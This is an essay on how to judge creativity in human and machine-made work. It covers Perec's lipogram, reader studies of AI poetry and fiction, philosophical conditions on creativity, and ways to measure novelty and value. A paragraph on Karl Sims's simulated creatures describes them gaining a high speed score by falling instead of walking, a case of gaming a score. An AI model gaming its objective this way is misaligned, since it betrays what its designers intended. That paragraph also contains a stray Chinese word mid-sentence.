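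The story's hero, Anton Voyl, disappears. His surname is roughly the French word *voyelle* ("vowel") without its e's. His friends look for him, and they tend to die when they come close to understanding what is missing. The chapter numbers run to 26, like the alphabet, but there is no chapter 5. The characters can't name what their world lacks because their only language lacks it too, but a reader who looks closely can see it.

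Many readers also find Perec's own history in the book. His father died in 1940 as a soldier in the French army, and the German occupiers deported his mother to Auschwitz in 1943. The French authorities later issued an *acte de disparition* for her. The critic Warren Motte has pointed out that the rule prevents Perec from writing *père*, *mère*, *parents*, *famille* or his own name. The narrator therefore can't use the words needed to talk about this loss directly. The letter's name also sounds much like *eux*, "them".

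Wright's earlier English novel, *Gadsby*, obeys the same rule for about 50,000 words. It is about a man who revives his declining town with the help of its young people, and the story has nothing to do with absence. If the book were rewritten with e's, it would no longer be a remarkable feat but would mean much the same, whereas *La Disparition* would lose the solution to its mystery. The missing e even more clearly conveys nothing in this weather forecast: "Rain will fall all day, and fog will sit on low ground until noon."

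The two accounts of expression differ over how much of the book's expressiveness would remain if a language model had produced the same text. The plot, the grammar and the missing chapter would still fit together, and on Davies's account the book would still present a world with something missing. But the model would have no parents to mourn. Collingwood's account does not fit the actual novel perfectly either, since Perec chose his rule in advance, as a carpenter chooses a plan, though he may have discovered what the rule allowed him to say only as he wrote. A judge who praises the book should specify how much of the praise depends on the text and how much depends on knowing who wrote it.

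### Judging form first and then the choices within it

Some early reviewers apparently failed to notice the missing letter. Their mistake reflects well on Perec's prose, but it also shows why a judge should begin by identifying the form and its constraints, including any the author chose to adopt. She should then check whether the text complies, which is mostly mechanical for letters, syllables and rhymes. After that, she should ask what the author's choices within those constraints convey.

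One way to judge whether a choice is expressive is to replace it with another that also obeys the rule and see what is lost. Renaming Voyl "Dupont" would keep the novel free of the letter e but remove a clue, while changing "fog" to "mist" in the forecast would lose hardly anything. If a text breaks a rule of its form, as irregular haiku do, the judge should ask what the break adds.

Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues (2026), in *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry*, followed a similar order. They had six language models write Japanese haiku until each had produced three acceptable poems for each season. To be accepted, a poem needed lines of 5, 7 and 5 morae (units of timing similar to syllables) and a suitable word for the season. They then mixed these poems with others from online haiku contests and asked 144 students at universities in Tokyo to rate qualities such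 as fluency and coherence from 1 to 5, and to guess who or what had written each poem.

The filter let readers concentrate on what the poems conveyed, but it also hid the models' failures. The share of poems that passed varied greatly between models, so judges who want to compare models should report compliance separately. Writing one line at a time made the counts more reliable but sometimes left the lines less connected in meaning. The filter also didn't test for the cut, a break between two parts of the poem that is as traditional in haiku as the season word.

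A model's success may also depend on which poetic form the judge asks for. In *Creating a digital poet*, Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026) spent seven months coaching GPT-4 in Hebrew poetry, using critiques and revisions but no retraining. It learned to write coherent free verse, but they couldn't get it to keep to classical rhyme and metre.

### An early checklist for fiction

Fiction usually has looser formal rules, so judging it depends mostly on the last question. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) tried to break that question into parts. They asked eight creative writing experts how they would assess a story, and reduced the 126 suggestions to 14 yes-or-no tests. They named these the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, after an older psychological test whose four headings (fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration) they borrowed. Several tests concern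 expression, such as whether a story balances its characters' inner lives with outward action and whether it has a subtext.

Ten other experts then applied the tests to 48 stories. Twelve came from *The New Yorker*, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote twelve from one-sentence summaries of the same plots. Three experts judged each story. The magazine's stories passed 84.7% of the tests on average, while the models' averages ranged from 9% for GPT-3.5 to 30% for Claude. The experts agreed moderately on individual tests, with a kappa of 0.41 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). They agreed more strongly on how many tests a story passed.

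All three models are long out of date, so the study now matters mainly for its method. Judges had to give a reason for every yes or no, which makes their verdicts much easier to check. Adding up the passes is less convincing, because one test is for diverse perspectives and a story may be better for staying inside one obsessive mind. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that a good story needn't pass every test, but their total still counts each one equally.

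### Telling human and machine poems apart

Most studies of machine poetry have instead asked readers whether a person wrote the poem. The best known is Porter and Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024). It used five poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and the first five that ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, produced in each poet's style. The 1,634 participants, few of whom read much poetry, each judged the ten poems for one poet. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and judged the machine's poems to be human-written more often than the poets' own. Another 696 people rated a selection of the poems on 14 qualities, and the machine's poems scored higher on all of them except originality, where there was no clear difference.

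Porter and Machery suggest that the machine's simpler poems were easier for non-experts to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for machine-generated incoherence. The computer scientist Ernest Davis judged the machine's poems harshly in his reply, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). The two positions are compatible, because people who rarely read poetry may well prefer a banal poem they understand to a good one they don't.

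More experienced readers have since done little better at identifying machine poems. Tohar and colleagues gave 50 humanities students and graduates three poems by their coached model and three by established poets. The readers called the human poems human 54% of the time and the model's poems human 52% of the time. With only 150 judgments of each kind, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 18 percentage points in favour of the human poems to 14 in favour of the model's. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), 16 people who knew English poetry correctly identified about 45% of machine poems and 42.5% of human ones. The paper concludes that AI has reached "absolute stylistic balance" with human poets, but 80 judgments of human poems are far too few to support that claim.

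In the haiku study, students correctly guessed whether a person or a model wrote a poem about half the time for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and the much smaller StableLM-7B, and 59% to 67% of the time for the other three models. They tended to attribute the poems they rated highly to people, but high ratings didn't make their guesses more accurate. Oddi and colleagues sensibly don't treat readers' failure to tell who wrote a poem as evidence of creativity, since readers may also fail when both poems are dull.

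*Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026) used a ranking, which is more informative than a guess. Five people majoring in Korean literature each ranked 40 sets of three poems by how naturally they read as human poetry. Each set contained a human poem, one by GPT-5.2 with a basic prompt and one by GPT-5.2 with guidance about form. With two points for first place and one for second, the human poems averaged 48.8 points per judge out of a possible 80, the guided poems 45.0 and the basic ones 26.2. The gap between the human and guided poems was not statistically significant, which doesn't prove that they were equally good, but guidance about form clearly made a large difference. However, the judges were ranking how human the poems seemed, and a poem can seem human without conveying much.

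### Where expert and lay readers part

Earlier studies of whether readers prefer AI or human writing gave conflicting results, with lay readers often favouring AI and experts favouring people. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) looked for an explanation in five datasets covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, coherence and changes of emotion, and trained a separate statistical model for each reader to predict that reader's preferences from these features. The readers fell into two groups. One group, mostly lay readers, gave most weight to readability and rich vocabulary. The other, mostly experts, cared more about the development of themes, rhetorical variety and how emotion changed over the story. But each dataset came from one type of reader, so lay readers and experts usually judged different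 stories, which may explain some of the difference between the groups.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) avoided this problem by giving both groups the same texts. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from master's programmes in creative writing, to write passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors. The writers received sample passages and a detailed description of the content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on each author's complete works. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between a human passage and an AI one without being told which was which. The writers never judged their own passages.

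| Readers and question | Chose prompted AI | Chose fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, better writing | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, better writing | 57% | 70% |
| Trained writers, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

The study reports its main results as odds ratios, which make the preferences look larger. If readers choose the AI passage with probability *p*, the ratio is the odds of choosing AI, *p*/(1 − *p*), divided by the odds of choosing the human text, (1 − *p*)/*p*, which equals the square of the ordinary odds. The trained writers' ratio of 1.87 for fine-tuned text therefore corresponds to the 58% in the table, not to a preference of nearly two to one. The percentages for prompted text come from the same calculation.

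When the models worked from a prompt, trained writers rejected most of the passages that general readers slightly preferred. After fine-tuning, both groups favoured the AI passages, general readers by a wider margin. Clichés seem to be part of the reason. Among trained writers, clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between how easily a prompted passage could be detected as AI and how little these writers liked it. After fine-tuning, they accounted for almost none of it.

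*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) seems to report the same expert judgments, so its results are not independent confirmation. It adds 131 lay judges and an analysis of the reasons both groups gave. Lay judges praised writing that flowed and was easy to follow, and called it "moving" or "powerful" without saying why. One complained about the very long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for them. Experts wrote longer explanations and more often pointed to particular lines, discussing the narrator's point of view, the imagery and what these revealed about a character.

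On Davies's account, this difference affects how to use the two groups' verdicts. "Moving" describes an effect on the reader, who may be responding to what the passage expresses or to a sad subject that the instructions supplied. An explanation of how the point of view or an image conveys a feeling is much better evidence of expressiveness. The trained writers also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did about which passage was better written. Their kappa was 0.41 for prompted text and 0.67 for fine-tuned text, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 for the general readers.

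The experiment is still a limited test of expressiveness because the instructions specified both the content and the voice. Collingwood would have called the task craft for both the people and the models, since all were aiming at a result that somebody else had already achieved. The fine-tuned model could imitate another author's style for a page, but the experiment didn't test whether it could find a style suited to a feeling that no author had already expressed. All three models have also since been superseded.

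Which readers to ask depends on whom the work is for. General readers can best judge whether a greeting card will please its buyers. For a difficult poem, people who know the form are better judges of what its choices convey, and they should quote the lines they rely on. Even they need clear instructions. One trained writer, after learning that AI had written some of the passages they preferred, admitted that they had looked mainly for readability and had perhaps chosen the easier passage over the more unusual one.

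## Deciding whether it matters how the idea was produced

The readers who preferred the fine-tuned passages did not know that a machine had written them. Some philosophers think that people need to know how a passage was produced before they can say whether it is creative. They add a process condition to the definition, under which a thing is creative only if it came about in a certain way.

### Things that look alike

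The usual argument compares things that look the same but have different histories. Brainard imagines a canvas covered with beautiful splashes and swirls of paint. If Jackson Pollock painted it, it may well be creative, but if it is a drop cloth that a muralist left on the floor, it probably isn't. Her other example is an abstract painting that turns out to be a stroke-for-stroke copy of another. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone admires an arrangement of stones on a beach and then learns that wind and waves put them there. That person may still enjoy looking at the stones but will probably stop calling the arrangement creative. If two things look exactly alike and only one is creative, the difference must lie outside their appearance, and the obvious candidate is how they were produced.

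The copy does little to support a new condition, because it already fails the requirement of novelty. The copyist had seen the original, so the design wasn't new to her. Psychological novelty always depends on what the maker already had in mind, so anyone who requires it already thinks that an idea's history matters to some extent. The drop cloth and the stones are better examples because they may be new and beautiful even though nobody meant to make them.

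Some theorists would still judge only the product. The philosopher Monroe Beardsley wrote in 1965 that creativity is located in "the work itself as it lives in the experience of the beholder". Teresa Amabile, whose experiments on rewards came up earlier, wrote in 2020 that judges "shouldn't need to know where a product came from". They could say that the drop cloth is creative, and that it seems otherwise only because people are thinking about the muralist, who wasn't. Gaut's best-known example invites the same confusion. Someone walking through a studio knocks over paints, which spill onto a canvas and form a beautiful, original picture. Gaut is surely right that this person was not creative, but it doesn't follow that the picture isn't. This explanation works less well for the stones. It still sounds wrong to call them creative, even though there is no person to confuse them with.

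### Agency and intention

The most common process condition is that an agent made the thing, and most versions add that the agent acted intentionally. Paul and Stokes, in *Attributing Creativity*, require at least that the thing be the non-accidental result of agency. Gaut requires "flair", which means that the maker has a purpose, understands the domain, uses judgment in applying its rules and evaluates the work along the way. Acting intentionally in some respect isn't enough. For example, a snowboarder who means only to go down the hill doesn't intentionally make the pleasing pattern that her tracks happen to form when seen from the air.

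Paul and Stokes give three arguments that whether something is creative depends on how it was produced, and say that none is conclusive alone. The first is about how people justify their judgments. If someone calls Pollock's *White Light* creative and a friend asks why, they will probably describe how Pollock spread the canvas on the floor, threw and dripped paint onto it, and moved about on it in a kind of trance. The second is about language. "That sunset is creative" sounds like nonsense, and so does "*Guernica* is creative, but no one is responsible for it". Paul and Stokes explain this by saying that "creative" is a term of praise and that people don't deserve praise for things they aren't responsible for. The third is about two imaginary worlds. In one, beautiful and useful objects simply appear when needed. In the other, the inhabitants produce them by instinct, as easily as they breathe.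 Paul and Stokes think neither world contains any creativity.

Maggie's answer shows that people mention the process, but she may be offering it as evidence. Knowing how Pollock worked helps show that he wasn't copying anyone and that the painting wasn't a fluke. Someone who thought only novelty and value mattered could have good reason to mention the same facts.

The second imaginary world is also less clear than the first. If its inhabitants instinctively produced the same web or nest every time, few people would call them creative. But if they produced a new and fitting song for every occasion, they might seem more creative than we are. They would be somewhat like Kant's genius, who can't explain where his ideas come from.

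The argument from language is stronger, but it needs the further claim that calling a thing "creative" also praises its maker. Praise doesn't always work this way, since people praise sunsets for being beautiful without holding anyone responsible. The claim is plausible because "creative" comes from "create", but it is close to the conclusion Paul and Stokes want to reach.

The best objection to requiring intention is that artists often start without a clear aim and can't explain afterwards how they made the work. Boden and the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan both raise it. Defenders of the condition can answer that a songwriter who never intended a particular melody did intend to write a song, and kept the melody because she thought it was good. This seems right, but it makes the condition much easier to meet, because an agent then needs only a general aim and some way of telling good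 results from bad ones. It is no longer obvious that software can't have both.

### Trees and evolution

A few writers attribute creativity to things that have no intentions. The psychologist Rudolf Arnheim said in 2001 that the arrangement of a tree's branches is creative, and Boden said in 2018 that natural processes such as evolution can be. Gaut replies that a tree can't act creatively because it has no beliefs or desires and so can't act at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people who believe in God can sensibly call nature creative because they think an agent made it, which fits Gaut's view.

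Evolution is a more serious counterexample than the stones. Waves leave an ugly arrangement as readily as a beautiful one, but natural selection tends to keep what works, so it is no accident that a wing suits flight. Adrian Currie and Derek Turner argued in 2023 that evolution even shows something like Gaut's flair, because lineages respond to obstacles. Brainard points out in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation* that a houseplant's growth towards the window is neither accidental nor intentional. The examples of the stones and the spilled paint show that accidents aren't creative, which doesn't establish that creativity has to be intentional.

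Computer simulations provide cases between accident and intention. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures that were supposed to learn to walk, and scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten seconds. Some of the best scorers had grown tall and rigid, and fell over instead of walking. Sims didn't intend this, so it would be odd to credit him with the idea. But it wasn't luck either, because selection had favoured creatures that fell fast. Someone who only wants to exclude accidents can call falling a creative way to获得 a high score, even though Sims wanted the creatures to walk, while someone who requires agency will say that nothing creative happened.

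### Copying, from people and from training data

Maria Kronfeldner, another philosopher, requires originality, meaning that the maker didn't copy. This explains why Newton and Leibniz could both be creative. It also makes the copied painting uncreative without appealing to agency.

Copying is hard to separate from influence. On Kronfeldner's account, as Brainard presents it, an action is original if it isn't fully caused by an existing work. But hardly anything is fully caused by one work. A copyist who changes the colour of one corner has added something of her own, and a poet who writes a sonnet has taken the form from other people. Originality therefore has to come in degrees, and someone has to decide which parts of a work must be original.

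A language model that reproduces a long passage from its training data word for word has copied it, even if the user has never seen the passage. A model that writes a new sonnet has taken only the form. Cases where the model restates a published idea in new words are harder to judge, because a search for matching text will find nothing.

One test is whether the model would have produced the idea if the source had been missing from its training data. If so, the model reached the idea independently, as Leibniz did with calculus. Otherwise, the idea is probably derivative, however new the wording. Retraining a large model without one paper is rarely practical, so evaluators usually have to search for similar ideas and estimate how likely it is that the model drew on them. Finding no source doesn't prove that there was none. If the model can search the web, evaluators may be able to answer the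 question by checking its log for the documents it retrieved before answering.

### Spontaneity and exact plans

Kronfeldner also requires spontaneity, meaning that the idea arrives without complete foresight or control. She argues that if you could foresee an idea exactly, you would already have it, and there would be nothing left to create.

Gaut's principle that a creative person can't know both her exact aim and her exact method beforehand makes a similar point. He calls it the ignorance principle, and Brainard illustrates it with two carpenters who build dollhouses. One follows an elaborate plan from a library book, while the other starts with a vague idea and works out the rest as she goes. Both dollhouses are beautiful, but only the second carpenter has been creative. (Whoever drew the plan in the library book may have been creative too.)

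The ignorance principle excludes little. Someone who multiplies two ten-digit numbers by hand knows how to do it but doesn't know the answer in advance, so the principle allows the multiplication to be creative. Gaut can reply that mechanical procedures are uncreative anyway. He considers Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, uncreative because it surveyed the possible moves and chose the one with the highest expected value. But then the multiplication is uncreative because the procedure is mechanical, and ignorance of the outcome matters little.

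Originality and spontaneity together don't seem to be enough for creativity, although Kronfeldner thinks they are. In Brainard's counterexample, someone wakes with a stiff arm and stretches it this way and that until it feels better. She isn't copying anyone or following a routine, and she may never have moved that way before. It would still be strange to call this a creative achievement.

Applying these conditions to a language model requires separating spontaneity from randomness. A model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and chooses one, usually with some randomness. If the temperature is zero, it always takes the most probable piece, and the same prompt should produce much the same text each time. But nobody foresaw that text the first time, so it can still be spontaneous in Kronfeldner's sense. Raising the temperature makes the output harder to predict without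 making it more creative, just as a composer doesn't become more spontaneous by rolling dice. Pearson and colleagues argue that a creative system needs some controlled unpredictability, since a system that only follows rules will repeat itself and a purely random one produces only accidents. Sampling falls between these extremes, but a moderately unpredictable model can still write one cliché after another.

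Whether a model follows an exact plan depends on the level of description. Every multiplication inside it follows a fixed rule, but nobody has written a recipe for its next sonnet, and the rules don't let anyone know the sonnet beforehand. Human brains presumably obey exact physical laws too, so exactness at the lowest level can't rule out creativity in machines alone. Brainard thinks GPT-4 may count as spontaneous because deep learning systems keep changing and growing more complex. This describes training better than use, since a released model's weights normally stay fixed until its developer updates them. A better argument is that the model's procedure, even when fixed, isn't a plan for any particular poem.

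A similar reply works against Ada Lovelace's 1843 claim that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". DeepMind trained AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, on about 160,000 human games and then had it play against earlier versions of itself. One setting in its search made it more likely to try moves that its training did not recommend. The philosopher Marta Halina argues that this let it go beyond what people had taught it. Lee Sedol, the champion it defeated in 2016, said that its play showed how uncreative much human play had been.

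### Whether a model has goals of its own

Brainard published her argument about "uncurious creation" in 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. She grants that language models produce new things, and that these may have epistemic value, but denies that the models are agents or are curious.

Her argument about agency is based on responsibility. She asked ChatGPT for a sonnet about cheese and got one that was funny and recognisably a sonnet. On one account, which she takes from Gary Watson, an agent deserves credit for an action only if it reveals what the agent stands for. The sonnet doesn't reveal that ChatGPT appreciates cheese, and the model would presumably have attacked cheese just as readily. On a more demanding account, from Susan Wolf, the maker must be able to see and appreciate the world as we do. Wolf says that if El Greco had painted elongated figures without being able to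 see that they were elongated, we should not judge him for that quality. By this reasoning, ChatGPT doesn't deserve credit for how its sonnet describes cheese, because it has never tasted any.

Brainard then argues that creativity requires curiosity, the motivation to find something out. ChatGPT doesn't pursue knowledge unless someone tells it to, and it told her that it had no preferences. Its reply about preferences is weak evidence, because training affects a model's statements about itself. The point about pursuing knowledge is better, but people also do creative work on goals that someone else has set, as Dr. Seuss did with his publisher's challenge.

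Brainard would answer that it mattered to Seuss how the book turned out, whereas nothing matters to ChatGPT. This explains the difference but makes the condition very strict. A bored designer who cares only about her fee might think of a brilliant logo. If she is creative, her curiosity can be no more than wanting to know what will satisfy the client. An AI system that runs tests to find out what will satisfy its user at least behaves the same way.

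Part of Brainard's evidence is also out of date. She relied on reports that GPT-4 had no "inner dialogue" and did not go back to criticise its answers unless a user asked. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* describes newer systems that divide a programming task into parts, test and debug the code, and return it only when it meets every requirement. These systems evaluate their work as they go, which is one part of what Gaut calls flair.

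Whether that makes them agents depends on what agency requires. Daniel Dennett held that we can legitimately attribute intentions to anything if doing so helps us predict its behaviour, and by that standard these systems have goals. If agency requires conscious desires, their success at programming is irrelevant. The philosopher Tom McClelland (2026) calls the dispute a stalemate, because defenders of machine creativity can always deny that agency requires consciousness.

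One could also give all the credit to people. The programmer and poet Allison Parrish writes code that generates poems, and she says that her book is by her, "not Allison Parrish and a poetry bot". Bozenhard's *Criss-Crossing Creativity* recounts that people in ancient Greece similarly denied credit to poets, whom they saw as mediums for the Muses. Pearson and colleagues object that users and programmers can't foresee what a large model will write, so they can't have intended it. But Jackson Pollock couldn't foresee every drip of paint either. It makes more sense to ask how much a person chose. Parrish, who writes her own code, chooses far more than someone who just types "a sonnet about cheese".

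### A separate name for what machines do

In *Updating the Standard Definition of Creativity to Account for the Artificial Creativity of AI* (2023), Runco, one of the two psychologists who wrote the standard definition, accepts that AI output can meet both of the definition's requirements. But he thinks the output lacks the authenticity and intentionality of human creativity, and suggests calling it "artificial creativity".

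The label "artificial creativity" lets people praise the output without saying anything about the machine's mind. However, it leaves open whether artificial creativity is a kind of creativity, as artificial light is a kind of light, or only resembles it, as artificial flowers resemble flowers. Authenticity is also difficult to assess. A human copywriter who praises a product she dislikes isn't being authentic in any ordinary sense, but her slogan may be very creative.

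Other recent writers put more weight on experience. In *The authenticity gap*, Kharkhurin and Corazza (2026) argue that generative AI only approximates the surface of authenticity because it lacks grounding in experience, and they treat it as a tool whose value depends on human purposes. In *Chinese philosophy exposes the limits of AI creativity*, Zappulli finds a similar view in the *Zhuangzi*, a classic Daoist text. Huizi receives an enormous gourd and destroys it because it is too heavy for a water container and too big for a ladle. Zhuangzi asks why he didn't use it to float on the rivers and lakes. Zappulli takes the story to show that creativity means seeing things in new ways, which requires a living body that interacts with the world.

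A language model could easily suggest floating on the gourd, so Zappulli has to say that the model reaches the suggestion by recombining words, whereas Zhuangzi sees the gourd differently. That may be true, and Aru (2024) likewise concludes that human and artificial products can be similar although the internal processes differ. But there may be more than one creative way to reach an idea. To show that the machine's process isn't creative, one would have to show that it lacks something creativity requires, not just that it differs from the human process.

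### Creativity as an ability

Langland-Hassan (2026) defends machine creativity by comparing a trained network to a guitar. If someone tunes a guitar to an open chord and strums it, the notes harmonise. This is no accident, even if the player didn't have that harmony in mind. Training tunes a network in a similar way, and genes and experience have tuned the songwriter Neil Young. A song from Young's subconscious, or from a network, can therefore be unintended without being a fluke.

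Pearson and colleagues think this is nearly right but too vague. A single good result could be luck, and a machine that always produced the same result wouldn't be creative, however well tuned it was. They propose that a system is creative if it has a stable ability to produce new and valuable things in a way that isn't random. Under this definition, intentions are evidence of the ability but not a requirement for it. Other evidence includes repeated success, a good explanation of how one did it, and adapting to obstacles. They discuss Emily Brontë as a possible counterexample because she wrote only one novel. But *Wuthering Heights* took planning and contains many smaller inventions, so it is reasonable to think she could have written another.

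This view explains why spilled paint doesn't make a person creative and why a stated intention makes people more confident that someone is. But on this view an oyster seems to have the ability too, because it reliably makes pearls, each slightly different and many of them beautiful. Pearson and colleagues could say that pearls are too similar to count as new, but they accept that trees can be creative, and leaves are also similar.

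Their proposal still sets a condition on the process, though a weaker one than agency, by requiring the ability to be the main cause of the product. A splash made when a great painter accidentally knocks over a pot of paint would not qualify. For machines, an evaluator can test this ability by giving a model many similar problems and seeing how often it produces a good new idea, which is much easier than finding out whether it wants anything.

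### What people's ratings can show

Philosophers on both sides appeal to how people use the word "creative", so it would help to know whether ordinary judgments depend on how an idea was produced. Pearson and colleagues describe a survey by Caterina Moruzzi (2022) in which people rated artificial agents significantly lower than humans for both agency and creativity. The two ratings also tended to rise and fall together. People might have answered this way because they think creativity requires agency, but a general dislike of machines could also have lowered both ratings.

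A labelling experiment is more informative. Researchers show everyone the same poem, but tell some readers that a person wrote it and others that a machine did. Any difference in the average ratings should then come from the label. If readers rate the poem as less creative when told a machine wrote it, they may think creativity requires an agent. They may also expect machine writing to be bad and read it less generously, or assume that the machine copied the poem.

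Ratings of other qualities help to separate these explanations. Suppose the machine label lowers a poem's average score for creativity by 2 points out of 10 and its score for rhythm by 1.5. The rhythm is the same whoever wrote the poem, so the drop in that score is a bias. If the bias affects both scores equally, a process condition could explain only the remaining half point of the drop in creativity. If the label lowered only the creativity score, a process condition would be much more likely.

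The best comparison would add a third group of readers, who are told that a person produced the poem by accident, for instance by dropping a box of word magnets. If this group's creativity ratings fell as much as those of readers told that a machine produced it, readers would seem to care about intention. If only the machine label lowered the ratings, prejudice against machines or a suspicion of copying would be a better explanation. Telling readers truthfully that nobody had found a source for the poem would reduce the suspicion of copying.

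Even a clear result would only establish how people use the word "creative". Moruzzi's respondents may well have agency in mind when they call something creative, but a laboratory choosing between research proposals may have no reason to care about agency.

### Judging the product alone or its history as well

When the aim is to choose an idea to use, it is usually best to judge the idea alone. A hospital deciding whether to try a new way of scheduling operations needs to know whether it is likely to work, which doesn't depend on the author's inner life. Hiding the author also prevents the bias that can come from knowing whether a person or a machine produced the idea. Judges still need to know about earlier work to tell whether the idea is new.

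The process matters more when someone deserves credit, or when people want to know what to expect from the same source in future. It can also matter to readers. The novelist Kazuo Ishiguro, whom Brainard quotes, said that stories are about one person telling another how something feels and asking whether it feels the same to them. Readers who want that from a story, rather than only a clever plot, have good reason to ask who wrote it.

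A sensible way to evaluate a machine's research proposal is to have judges score it without knowing its source, then check separately for copying and luck. The evaluator should record the prompt, the documents the model retrieved, the number of attempts and who chose among them. If a researcher generated 500 proposals and submitted the best, her choice supplied about 9 bits of selection (2⁹ is 512), so some of the credit is hers. Nobody can yet check whether the model was conscious or curious, so the verdict on the proposal shouldn't depend on that. The evaluator can call the proposal creative without deciding whether the model is.

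## Measuring novelty and value in machine-generated ideas

Even when judges don't know whether a person or a machine wrote a proposal, an evaluator has to choose a reference set to compare it with, a way to measure how much it differs from that set, and a measure of its value. Each choice can change the verdict.

### What the idea has to be new to

*Creative Priming* compares a model's new responses with the same model's earlier responses to the same prompt. It uses this comparison mainly because anyone with a record of the model's behaviour can make it, whereas showing that an idea is new in history is nearly impossible, except in a few areas such as mathematics, where people know which conjectures are open. The drawback is that the record shows only the model's own habits. A model that has always suggested using a brick as a doorstop will score well for suggesting an ordinary use, such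 as building a wall.

Comparing the model with people avoids this problem, but the result depends on which people are chosen. A use for a brick that no schoolchild mentions may be familiar to architects. The instructions also matter, because people asked for unusual uses give different answers from people asked only for uses.

The natural reference set for a research proposal is the published record up to the day the model wrote the proposal. This set omits ideas that researchers had but never published, including many they tried without success. It is also too large for anyone to read, so evaluators rely on a search that may miss the same idea in different words. Adding documents to a reference set can only bring an idea's nearest neighbour closer, so novelty scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same set.

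### Counting rare answers and measuring distance

For short answers, the simplest measure of novelty is rarity, which can be scored as one minus the share of people who gave the answer. Suppose 200 people list uses for a brick, and 60 say "doorstop" while 2 suggest grinding it up for pigment. The doorstop scores 1 − 60/200 = 0.70 and the pigment scores 1 − 2/200 = 0.99. Someone first has to decide whether "prop a door open" is the same answer as "doorstop", and splitting answers finely makes all of them look rarer. Small samples are also misleading, because an answer that one person in twenty would give has a 36% chance of not appearing in a sample of twenty people.

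Rarity doesn't work as a measure for longer texts because people hardly ever write the same paragraph. Researchers therefore represent each text as a vector and measure the distance between two texts as one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, as in the word test described earlier. Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses three. Suppose the task is to reduce food waste in a school canteen and the reference set contains ten proposals. Nine are for smaller portions, with the vector (1, 0, 0), and one is for composting, with the vector (0, 1, 0).

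| New proposal | Vector | Average distance from the ten | Distance from the nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller plates | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Letting pupils vote on the menu | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Composting | (0, 1, 0) | 0.90 | 0 |

The vote, for example, is 0.4 away from each of the nine proposals for smaller portions and 1 away from composting, so its average distance is (9 × 0.4 + 1)/10 = 0.46. Composting has by far the highest average because it differs from what most people suggested, even though it exactly repeats a proposal already in the set.

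*Creative Priming* uses the average distance. This makes sense when the aim is to move a model away from its usual answers, but it wouldn't catch a copied idea. For a research proposal, the distance from the nearest document is more useful, and someone should then read that document. Vectors tend to represent the topic of a text better than its claims. "This drug lowers blood pressure" and "this drug does not lower blood pressure" will usually have similar vectors, even if one would be a discovery. Distance also can't replace a measure of value, since random words score well on distance.

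### Tests, later use and opinion

When an idea can be tested, the test is the best measure of its value, such as timing a program to see whether a change makes it faster. Most ideas have no such test, or have one that takes months, so evaluators look for a substitute.

Later use is one substitute measure of value. *TastyBench* measures a paper's value by how quickly other papers cite it, and tests whether models can predict from summaries which of two papers will gain citations faster. Frontier models were bad at this. But the benchmark's developers suspect that citations are a flawed measure, and they are probably right, because a paper can attract citations by having famous authors or a fashionable subject.

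*IdeaTaste* (2026) instead measures how closely language models' proposals match the research published afterwards. Six models received a snapshot of the literature that ended in 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas, for comparison with what researchers in those areas published in 2026. The models reached about 26% of the human level for the papers they cited and 18% for the ideas themselves. As groups, they could cite as widely as a research community and take up its tasks and methods, but they rarely arrived at the specific approaches its members chose.

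This is an interesting test of whether models produce ideas like a research community's, but a poor measure of creativity. A proposal that nobody else thought of scores badly whether it was foolish or ahead of its time. A proposal from Lobachevsky for a geometry without the parallel postulate would have matched very little of what mathematicians published the following year.

The other substitute is expert opinion. Experts can immediately rate anything, including poems, but their ratings are useful only if the experts agree to some extent.

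### Amabile's consensual assessment technique

The standard way to collect creativity ratings is the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. It treats a product as creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree that it is. In some of her studies, children made collages from the same set of paper shapes and artists rated the results.

The judges should know the field. They work alone, and nobody gives them a definition of creativity or trains them to agree. Each sees the products in a different random order and rates them relative to one another, rather than against the great works in the field. They also rate other qualities, such as technical skill, so the researcher can check whether they distinguished creative work from well-made work.

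The researcher then checks how well the judges agree, usually with correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two judges' scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Judges can have a correlation of 1 without giving the same scores. If one judge gives three collages 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1, even though the second judge scored every collage two points higher.

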